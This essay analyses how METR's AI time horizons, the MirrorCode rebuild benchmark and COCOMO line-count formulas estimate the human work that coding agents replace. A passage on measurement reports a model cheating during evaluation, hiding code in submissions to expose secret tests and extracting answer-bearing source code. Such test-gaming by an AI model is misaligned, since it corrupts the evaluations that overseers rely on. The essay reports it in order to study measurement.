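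*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task gets about four human attempts. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. If one engineer needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

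Each agent then makes six independent runs at every task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and α and β are numbers that the fit determines for each agent. At the 50% horizon h, the left side is zero, so log₂ h = α / β. The curve can then be written in terms of the horizon:

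p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(t / h)))

Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope β of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings above it, so the predicted rate is about 23%. The agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 80%, is about 48 minutes.

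A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted one task several times, all attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the attempts were independent.

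This affects long builds because a harness can restart a failed agent any number of times. The earlier rule that an agent with success probability p needs 1/p attempts on average assumed that attempts are independent. In practice, restarts help on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds but only add agent-hours on tasks where it always fails.

### Horizons beside announced runtimes

One of the original paper's main authors, in a note for METR on common misreadings, describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents are usually several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. They take fewer actions because they often write code in one attempt and have less to look up. METR doesn't publish the agents' exact times because they vary too much with the model's provider and the agent's setup.

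Three models have both a METR time horizon and a runtime reported in the announcements or press coverage. The horizons below all come from METR's older suite of 170 tasks, as listed in its *Time Horizon 1.1*.

| Model | Reported runtime | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | seven hours | 86 minutes | 44 to 144 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 30 hours | 122 minutes | 59 to 252 minutes |
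| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | more than 24 hours | 173 minutes | 81 to 411 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5's 30-hour runtime is about 15 times its two-hour horizon, but the two figures measure different things. The runtime is the time the agent spent on a project, and nobody measured how long the project would take a human. The horizon is in human time, and the model probably needed much less than two hours on the tasks of that length that it completed.

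The figures also measure different things, since developers reported the longest runs they had seen, while the horizon is the task length at which a model has even odds of success. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon would still have about an 8% chance of completing a task that takes a person 32 hours. A developer who tried a dozen such tasks could expect one success and report it truthfully.

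An agent can also build a workplace chat program in pieces, adding channels, then search, then file sharing, and testing each before starting the next. If most of these pieces would each take a person less than two hours, the agent could work for 30 hours without completing any task far beyond its time horizon.

Runtime and horizon rank these models differently. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a longer estimated horizon than Sonnet 4.5 but a shorter announced runtime, although the horizon intervals overlap so much that the difference in horizon may not be real. Between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the reported runtime rose more than fourfold while the estimated horizon rose by about 40%. If the horizon had grown as fast as the runtime, Sonnet 4.5 would have reached about six hours, well above the top of its interval.

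People misread the horizon in other ways too. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that posts sharing METR's chart often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects this inference because its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that a program can't score. According to METR's note, a 50% horizon of a given length also doesn't mean that someone can delegate all shorter tasks, since some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. The suite can't be used to measure a 99% horizon, which would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

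### Why a thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task

METR counts a task as long only if the work is coherent and can't be trivially split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for a few facts doesn't count as long either, since many people could each search a part. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

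This rule matters more than any other part of the method when a build uses many agents. A project that would take a person 1,000 hours might divide cleanly into 500 two-hour components, each with a reliable test. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would succeed on about 86% of two-hour tasks. It could therefore finish around 430 of the components at the first attempt and some of the others after restarts, completing most of the project without doing any task that would take a person more than two hours.

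An agent that gets each component right 99% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of getting all 500 right on the first attempt. The tests let the harness find the faulty components and assign them again, so the success of a large tested build may depend as much on its test suite as on the model's time horizon.

Building Anthropic's C compiler involved both kinds of work. The separate failing tests in the early stage resembled the thousand maths problems. Compiling the Linux kernel was closer to METR's idea of a long task, and all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini's new test program let the agents make progress again by splitting the kernel work into separate faults, so a person had removed the long task for them.

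A good objection to applying the rule strictly is that human teams also divide ten person-years of work into pieces that take a few days, and nobody concludes that the team can only do tasks of a few days. Someone has to decide where the parts meet, keep the design consistent and find faults that involve several parts at once. The parts of a compiler depend on each other, unlike a set of unrelated maths problems, and the word "trivially" in METR's rule allows for this difference. If the agents divide the work and join the parts themselves, they deserve credit for it.

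Such credit would belong to the whole system of agents, harness and tests, and METR's published figures don't measure how often such a system succeeds. One finished build is a single success, and measuring the system's horizon would require giving it many projects of different sizes, each with a known human time, and recording the failures as well as the successes. METR's tasks also involve no human interaction after the start. According to METR's note, it is therefore unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, because an AI might work for three years with a manager's feedback or entirely alone.

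For the same reasons, agent-hours can't be converted into a horizon. A total of 1,000 agent-hours could come from a thousand agents each spending an hour on an unrelated bug, or from one agent working on a single problem for six weeks. A conversion would need information that the total doesn't include, namely the longest piece of work that nobody could split, how long a human would take to do it, and the agent's success rate on pieces of that length.

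The same gap explains how agents can complete projects that seem far beyond their horizons. Sumner's estimate for Bun comes to about 6,000 human hours, roughly 150 times the horizon of the best public models, which is now about a work week. But the Bun agents translated 1,448 files, mostly one at a time, and had more than a million existing checks to guide them. The rewrite is therefore consistent with a horizon of about 40 hours and doesn't show that the model had one of 6,000 hours.

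### Longer tasks, fewer timed humans

METR's measurements have become less certain as models have improved. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

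The intervals then grew much wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure literally. When a model solves nearly every task in the suite, only a handful of long tasks determine where its curve crosses 50%, and changing a few of them can move the result by many hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

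Cheating also made it hard to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR (2026) evaluated the model in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. In one case, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Timing more people wouldn't fix this, because the uncertainty is over whether the agent did the task at all.

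In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take humans far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same article says the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by about ten in a year.

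Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so a horizon of a work week is a much less direct measurement than GPT-5's horizon of two hours. Agents are still tested on the tasks closest in length to a real software project, but the human times for those tasks are mostly estimated.

The growth rate also depends on which tasks and years METR includes. In the original data, horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one. The new suite made the trend steeper because it lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A doubling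 time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the range of these recent figures.

The test software also affects the estimates, though less. With the old tasks unchanged, moving from METR's own testing system to one called Inspect raised the estimate for Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270 minutes. These shifts are well inside the intervals, but they are large enough that ranking two models whose horizons differ by 20% means little, as METR's author also says.

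Models did less well on the open-ended tasks in the November update. METR asked them to design AI evaluations that its staff could use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. Faisal also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real assignments from its employees than on METR's original tasks. A week-long horizon therefore applies to work that a program can check, such as porting software with an existing test suite, and less to deciding what software to build.

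### What a person already knows

METR's human hours measure how long tasks take people who are new to them. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelance contractor, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. People who do similar work every day have more context, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take.

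In METR's original paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to resolve issues in its code. If the same ratio applied, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to about two to eight hours of a maintainer's time.

That probably exaggerates the effect for long projects, since much of the delay comes from learning the code. Suppose a newcomer needs 20 hours to learn a codebase and then works as fast as the maintainer. The newcomer would take 11 times as long on a fix that takes the maintainer two hours, but only 10% longer on a project that takes the maintainer 200. Real newcomers keep running into things they don't know, so the gap would close more slowly than this. Still, a ratio measured on single issues shouldn't be applied to a project of several person-years.

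The right human comparison depends on who would otherwise do the work. Anthropic's compiler was a new project with no existing maintainers, so a skilled newcomer is a reasonable standard. For Bun, the alternative was the existing team, and Sumner's estimate refers to engineers who knew the code well. Contractors would presumably have needed more than three person-years. Sumner's hours and METR's hours are therefore different units, and they also differ in that Sumner's are an opinion and METR's are partly a measurement.

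Context also affects the last factor in the accounting identity, the number of human hours that each productive agent-hour replaces. METR's remark that agents are several times faster suggests that this factor is well above one on short tasks. But suppose an agent fixes an issue four times as fast as a contractor, and a maintainer could fix it five times as fast as the contractor. Each agent-hour then replaces four contractor hours but only 0.8 maintainer hours. A conversion rate is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whose hours are being replaced.

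Skill has a smaller but similar effect. METR's author says top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster than the people METR hired. The author estimates that different reasonable conventions for the human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

### Failed attempts and errors in the human times

Leaving out failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two engineers finish a task in three and five hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR would rate the task at the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(3 × 5), or about 3.9 hours. The third attempt suggests that the task can take more than eight hours. Counting that attempt as just eight hours would raise the mean to about 4.9.

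METR's author accepts that counting failures in this way would make the measured task lengths longer. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with difficulty. This concern is reasonable because a contractor losing interest after an hour is little evidence of how long the work takes. But some people fail because a task is hard, and dropping every failure removes those cases too.

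In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the failed attempts included, and horizons rose by 28–47%. Leaving out failed attempts therefore biases the estimates in the opposite direction from missing context. The two biases depend on different features of a task, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

The same reanalysis accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. The effect would be larger if the human times were all wrong in the same direction. An error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 or 92 hours.

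Doubling times, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation. The algebra explains why. If every human time is too high by a factor c, then every horizon is too high by the same factor, and

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

On METR's logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope. Only an error that varies with task length can change the doubling time, and its effect is limited when task lengths span such a wide range. Suppose the human times are right for four-minute tasks but twice too high for 16-hour tasks. The measured growth from four minutes to 16 hours is 7.9 doublings, but the true growth is from four minutes to eight hours, or 6.9 doublings, so the true doubling time is about 15% longer than measured.

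METR's author defends the trend with the same argument, noting that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. The note also includes a concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration during 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a related possibility that the public data can't confirm or rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger engineers, those tasks would look too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

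All this makes METR's data better evidence for how fast agents are improving than for how much they can do at a given moment. Its author accepts this and calls the long-run slope one of the most important numbers to estimate. But anyone judging the size of a single build needs to know the level of ability at the time, and that estimate may well be off by a factor of two or more.

### The shape of the curve

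The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line in the formula with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, while the relation is close to linear elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

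Their curves predicted results on tasks outside the fitted data better than the straight-line version did, by all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement is for GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes recent horizons.

METR had considered using a spline. A METR author recommends one for anyone with a large enough benchmark, but says METR used the simpler curve because it wanted a method that people could easily understand, had too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and needs about 300,000 fits to calculate its intervals. A METR research note from March 2026 also tried a separate spline for each model, which did no better than a logistic curve with a common slope. Nguyen and Fithian think their version succeeded because all the models share one spline.

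Their finding still matters for long builds, because the available tasks go up to about 30 human hours and we have no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty flattens again between a week and a month, horizons could jump with little improvement in the models. A steep rise in difficulty would make progress appear to have stalled.

Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside METR's suite. METR's author mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance software jobs and a model's success rate on them, and does not know why. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, so this finding casts some doubt on human time as a measure of difficulty, even within software. On visual computer tasks, such as operating programs through the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on METR's software tasks.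 An agent building an application with a graphical interface may therefore write the code easily but struggle to check how the application looks and responds.

Extending the logistic curve to the scale of a large build gives almost arbitrary results. One alternative is to assume a constant risk of failure per human hour of work, which makes the chance of success 2^(−t/h), where t is the task's length in human hours and h is the 50% horizon. With a four-hour horizon, this gives 84% on one-hour tasks and 6% on 16-hour tasks, compared with 77% and 23% on the logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both forms to a collection of maths and programming problems. Both forms ranked the models nearly the same and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, so such data provide little basis for choosing between them. On a task of 1,000 human hours,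 however, the logistic curve predicts success about once in 120 attempts, while the constant-risk curve predicts a success rate of practically zero.

Both curves compare different tasks, so neither describes what happens as one agent works through one long project. Success might fall with length because long tasks contain more steps, or because each of their steps is harder. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tried to estimate the risk of failure within a task from METR's records, which cover about 41,600 runs on the old suite and 24,000 on the new one. Its results depend on assuming that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and on some way of converting the number of steps in a run into human time. METR's horizons therefore can't give the hourly chance of failure needed to predict the outcome of a 30-hour run, even for a model whose horizon is well established.

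## Estimating human effort for projects nobody has timed

METR has about four people attempt a typical task to measure how long it takes humans. Sumner estimates that the Bun rewrite would take a team three person-years, so having four teams do it would take twelve person-years and yield one data point. For projects that take people months, human time is therefore almost always estimated from expert judgement, a formula or the records of an earlier project.

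Expert judgement means asking someone who knows the kind of software involved. Sumner's estimate for Bun and Toub's for the Copilot runtime are both of this type. The method assumes that the expert has seen comparable work and has the right task in mind, including the dull parts. Experts who plan software projects tend to guess low. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) found that 60–80% of projects overran their planned effort or schedule, by 30–40% on average. Those planners could learn from their errors because somebody then did the work. Nobody is likely to redo an agent's finished project by hand, so errors in the estimate stay uncorrected, including any that arise because the expert wants the number to be large.

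A formula can estimate effort without an expert. It converts a property of the finished program that a computer can count, nearly always the number of lines, into months of human effort at a rate fitted to past projects. This assumes that the new code relates to human effort in the same way as the code in those projects did.

Historical records have the big advantage of showing how many hours people actually worked on a similar project, but someone has to decide which project is similar enough. Those hours also include work that the earlier team had to do but a later team could skip.

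### Rebuilding 25 programs without their source

MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, records runtime, cost and outcome for the same run. Company announcements rarely include all three. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include small Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, and interpreters for programming languages.

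The agent can run the original program with any input and observe the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access and no third-party libraries. Epoch AI then checks the new program with hundreds or thousands of tests. To pass, the program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages. An agent that could see every test might store the right answers in a table, so on average 34% of the tests stay hidden.

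Scoring takes place on a separate system without the original program, which stops an agent from submitting a thin wrapper around it. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded. Given the trouble METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, these measures make a high MirrorCode score more credible than a high score on a suite where the agent might find the answers.

The benchmark also has a clear endpoint, which most announced builds lack, because a MirrorCode agent can stop when its program passes the tests. In an Epoch AI podcast recorded before the release, Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main developer, said his impression was that Carlini had ended the C compiler experiment largely on gut feeling, when progress seemed to be stalling. If so, the experiment's two-week length partly reflects his choice of when to stop.

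MirrorCode runs a single agent on the task, so the runtime is also the upper limit on agent-hours.

MirrorCode reports the agent's budget and score, but not how long a person would need to reach that score, which METR's definition of human-equivalent expenditure also requires.

### What 14 hours of work on gotree replaced

The best-known result is Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree, a Go toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands for handling evolutionary trees. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

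At 40 hours a week, that range has the following consequences.

| Human estimate | Human hours | Human hours per hour of runtime | Agent cost per human hour replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 80 | about 6 | $3.14 |
| 17 weeks | 680 | about 49 | $0.37 |

The runtime and the cost are precise, but the ratio is as uncertain as the human estimate. It also depends on how many hours count as a week. Comparing 14 hours with two to 17 calendar weeks, including nights and weekends, would give a ratio between 24 and 204.

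The estimate is expert judgement. In the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski called the benchmark's human times "guesses" and added, "We don't have data on this." He was discussing a different program, which converts Markdown text into web pages and has about 16,000 lines of C in its reference version. He guessed that an experienced engineer would need multiple weeks to rebuild it, but called this extremely speculative. A range as wide as gotree's conveys this uncertainty better than Sumner's single figure for Bun.

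The lower end looks optimistic. Writing 16,000 lines in 80 hours means finishing 200 lines an hour while also working out what the program should do and testing it. At 680 hours the rate is about 24 lines an hour, which is still fast for code that has to match another program exactly. These rates make the upper half of the range more believable, though they don't rule out two weeks, because an engineer might need much less code than the original contains. If the true figure is in the upper half, the agent replaced at least 27 human hours per hour of runtime.

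"Rebuilt" also needs qualifying, because even the best versions of gotree passed only 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They failed on one unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. The benchmark requires a program to pass every test, so none of these runs counts as a solution. That rule is severe, since a program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 2,001 only about 14% of the time.

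The failed case would hardly matter to most users, but it might matter more for the human comparison, because the last few mismatches in an exact copy can take disproportionately long to find. An estimate for a perfect copy would then be too high for the program the agent delivered.

The human estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is also for an engineer following MirrorCode's rules, who would have to write replacements for ordinary libraries and reproduce the original's bugs along with its features. A company that wanted its own version of gotree would do neither, so the estimate doesn't measure the effort needed to build a useful replacement.

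### The 19-day run

The longest run that Epoch AI describes, an attempt at one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Epoch AI cites the run as an example of how much the benchmark allows agents to spend, but does not report its score.

The run probably failed by the strict rule. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any task in the largest of the benchmark's three size groups. It also reports that models that fall short typically still pass at least 90% of the tests, so the run may have produced a program that mostly worked.

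Other accounts of the results seem more favourable. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the benchmark's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 466*, as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented Pkl, an Apple configuration language much larger than gotree. The paper also calls gotree a success despite its one failed test, so the accounts probably differ because the paper counts near-perfect copies as successes and The Decoder counts only perfect ones.

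The 19-day run lasted about 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost about 10 times as much. It cost $5.70 an hour, compared with $18 for gotree. The lower hourly cost could mean that the agent spent more of its time waiting for slow tests, or that its model was slower or cheaper.

Even if the longer run had succeeded, it would have replaced less human work per hour of runtime than gotree. It lasted 19 days, or 456 hours. If a person would need one month for the task, or about 173 working hours, each hour of runtime would have replaced less than 25 minutes of human work. If a person would need six months, each hour would have replaced 2.3 hours. Both figures are below the lowest estimate for gotree.

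Epoch AI describes the human effort for its hardest programs only in broad terms. Its benchmark page says a person would take months to complete the most complex tasks, while *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says "weeks to months" for the hardest programs.

### More money and more success

When budgets are small, raising them clearly matters. Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. A $10 limit would have ended the gotree run after about 4% of its eventual spending, and the result would have been recorded as a failure of the model.

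Performance on the largest programs is less clear. In the paper's experiments, agents could use a billion tokens per attempt, and more on the largest programs. Adamczewski said before the release that the best systems could not finish the hardest tasks with up to about a billion tokens. His best guess, though he was very uncertain, was that with more tokens they could do everything up to about 100,000 lines. The results The Decoder reports don't support that guess for perfect copies, but stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

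Comparisons between models show no simple link between spending and success. In June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as the older GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. Isolating the effect of budget would require running the same model on the same tasks under several spending limits, because different models also differ in price and ability.

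The solve rates are averages, and counting only the best run for each program makes the results look stronger. According to Clark, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. The programs with a perfect run make up 68% of the total, well above the best single model's 56%. An announcement that described only the best runs could report 21 successes or near-successes. The agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

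Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses a harder set of tasks. It drops the small programs and runs the other 15 in two programming languages each, usually the popular Go and the much rarer Ada. Every model gets three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The leaderboard's scores therefore can't be compared with the 56% from June.

These limits would have ended the 19-day run after a week. The token limit is less likely to cut a run short. With the mix of cached, new and output tokens that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 10 billion tokens would cost about $6,700 at Fable 5.2's prices. That is more than twice the cost of the 19-day run.

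### Code the model may have seen before

All the target programs except those in the private test set are public, and Epoch AI warns that models were probably trained on the original code of open-source targets. A model that has memorized part of gotree has an advantage over an engineer who has never read it, so the ratio of human time to runtime would partly measure memorization.

Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents succeeded on several programs that showed none and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them, and expects the agents' ability to carry over to unfamiliar programs.

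That conclusion seems reasonable about whether agents can rebuild programs at all, but it gives less assurance about the size of their speed advantage. A model that had never seen gotree might still be able to rebuild it but need 40 hours instead of 14, which would lower the ratio from 6–49 to 2–17. The screen can't show whether having seen the program shortened any single run.

### Developer-years from lines of code

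Many of the "developer-year" figures attached to software come from the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in *Software Engineering Economics* in 1981. Boehm fitted it to 63 completed projects. In its basic form, for a small team doing a familiar kind of work, the model is

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The exponent is slightly above one because larger projects need more coordination. Doubling the number of lines multiplies the effort by 2^1.05, or about 2.07. The estimate covers design, coding, testing, and the related management and documentation. A person-month is 152 working hours.

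For gotree's 16,000 lines, the calculation is

2.4 × 16^1.05 = 2.4 × 18.4 ≈ 44 person-months

That is about 6,700 hours, roughly 10 times the top of Epoch AI's range of 80 to 680 hours and 84 times the bottom. Boehm's companion schedule formula, 2.5 × (person-months)^0.38, gives a duration of about ten and a half months, which implies a team of about four people.

COCOMO's estimate implies that each person finishes about 2.4 lines of code an hour, because it includes the time a complete project spends on meetings, documents and tests. Epoch AI's range implies 24 to 200 lines an hour. For one engineer copying a program whose behaviour is already fixed, 2.4 lines an hour is probably much too slow and 200 much too fast.

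Boehm reported that the basic formula's estimates came within a factor of two of the true effort only about 60% of the time, even on the projects he used to develop it. He recommended a fuller version that adjusts for 15 features of a project, such as the ability of the team and the reliability the software needs. Automatic tools usually skip these adjustments. SLOCCount, a widely used program by David Wheeler, counts lines and prints an estimate from the basic formula, and later tools such as scc do much the same. A person can run one of them on an AI-written program and get an estimate in developer-years within seconds, without providing any information about the project beyond its code.

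### Paying by the line

The weakness of estimating effort from lines of code is that writing twice as much code for the same functions roughly doubles the estimate. COCOMO gives about 25 person-years for a program of 100,000 lines, the length of Anthropic's C compiler. If the agents had needed 200,000 lines for a compiler that did exactly the same things, they would appear to have replaced about 52 person-years of labour, even though the longer compiler would be harder to maintain.

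Lines of code worked tolerably as a measure of effort for human teams. Each extra line takes a person time to write and check, so people had a reason to keep code short, and a long program usually meant a large job. An agent can generate thousands of extra lines for a few dollars, so length no longer tracks effort in the way the formula assumes.

*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026) describes a second AI-built compiler. It was built by Genesis, a system that keeps the project's accepted versions while replacing its agents as they finish. Using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, Genesis produced a C compiler of about 250,000 lines in more than 120 hours, with over 1,000 agent runs and $44 of tokens. The compiler passed all of one standard test collection and most of two others.

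| Program | Lines | COCOMO estimate |
|---|---|---|
| gotree, original | 16,000 | 3.7 person-years |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 100,000 | 25 person-years |
| Genesis C compiler | 250,000 | 66 person-years |
| Bun, original in Zig | 535,496 | 147 person-years |
| Bun, Rust code at the time of Sumner's post | about 780,000 | 218 person-years |
| Bun, lines added by the merged change | 1,009,272 | 285 person-years |

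The test results don't support ranking the Genesis compiler above Anthropic's, which also passed most established test collections and could build Linux. Taken literally, though, the effort estimates would make Genesis 2.6 times the achievement of Anthropic's compiler for about 0.2% of the cost, with each developer-year costing 67 cents. The Genesis figure refers to "tracked" lines, meaning everything under version control, which can include tests and notes as well as the compiler.

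The Bun rows cover essentially the same program, but the last estimate is nearly double the first. Even the lowest estimate is about 49 times Sumner's own figure.

Conversely, a better program can get a lower estimate. Cheng also used Genesis to rewrite 13 modules of MESA, a collection of programs for simulating stars. More than 100,000 lines of Fortran became nearly 90,000 lines of Rust, and the new version ran 1.55 to 6.87 times as fast on six numerical tasks. COCOMO's effort estimate would be about a tenth lower for the faster version than for the original because the code is shorter.

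Even the number of lines in an existing program can be hard to determine. Clark gives Pkl 61,000 lines in total, while Adamczewski put it at roughly 100,000, excluding the libraries it depends on. The formula gives 15 person-years for the first count and 25 for the second.

MirrorCode's qsv_select selects and reorders the columns of a data table. Clark lists it at 87,000 lines, which COCOMO converts to about 22 person-years. Most of that code presumably serves other functions of the larger program it comes from, so an engineer asked only to select and reorder columns would not write it.

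### Why a rebuild is not an ordinary project

Most of the teams behind Boehm's data had to design a new system, so they had no finished copy to run when they disagreed about the right output. In MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program as many times as needed, and the visible tests show how much work remains. An engineer rebuilding the same program would have these advantages too, which is a good reason to expect Epoch AI's estimate to be lower than the formula's.

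Translating code removes more of the work, because the structure of the program already exists. Boehm allowed for this with a separate rule for adapted software, which reduces the number of lines before the main formula is applied:

share of lines counted = 0.4 × share of design changed + 0.3 × share of code changed + 0.3 × share of integration work needed

For a translation that keeps the whole design but rewrites all the code and retests everything, the result is 0 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 60%. Applying that percentage to Bun's 535,496 original lines lowers the estimate from 147 person-years to about 86. This is a fairer use of the model than running SLOCCount on the finished Rust code, but the estimate is still 29 times Sumner's figure.

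Sumner could be too optimistic about his team, and some of the gap may reflect better tools since the 1970s. Modern programmers have fast compilers, version control and automatic tests, and Bun came with more than a million checks. But three engineers would have to translate 535,496 lines in about 6,000 hours. That is about 89 lines an hour, including debugging, which is very fast by hand. The right answer may lie well above three person-years and well below 86.

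COCOMO does have one advantage over expert judgement, in that anyone can repeat the calculation. If similar people or agents wrote two programs in the same language, in a similar style and for the same kind of work, the ratio of the two estimates may give some indication of the programs' relative size. The estimates themselves, in person-years, are much harder to defend when an agent wrote the code.

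### What the earlier project had to discover

A historical record of effort avoids the problem with counting lines of code, but it may cover different work from what is being estimated. One often-cited record is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers wrote a computer-checked mathematical proof that its code follows its specification. Anthropic cited the project's 20 person-years in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), an October announcement about Claude writing machine-checked proofs for open-source software.

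*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that the proof took about 20 person-years. About 9 of those went into general tools, libraries and methods for writing such proofs, and the other 11 went into the proof for this particular kernel. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel, using the same methods, to take about 6 person-years.

There are three defensible human equivalents for a proof of this kind, and the largest is more than three times the smallest. Which one applies depends on what the agent had to work out for itself. An agent that uses existing proof software, and whose model has learned from published proofs, starts with much of what the first team spent years developing. Its work is closer to repeating such a proof than to producing the first one, so the fair human equivalent is nearer to 6 person-years than to 20. The higher figure would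 be fair for an agent that had to invent the method.

The historical method still requires some judgement. The 20 person-years come from the record, but the 6 are a forecast by experts, because someone who knows the field has to estimate how much of the original work a later team could avoid. This is a better basis than a guess without any record, since the estimator starts from hours that people actually worked.

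Effort estimates based on another proof also require that the two proofs establish similar properties. The seL4 proof covers the full behaviour of the kernel's C code. Some of the proofs Anthropic announced establish a narrower claim, such as that a test program can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. The twenty person-years spent on the seL4 proof explain why earlier teams rarely attempted formal verification, but they don't indicate how much effort each of the announced proofs would take.

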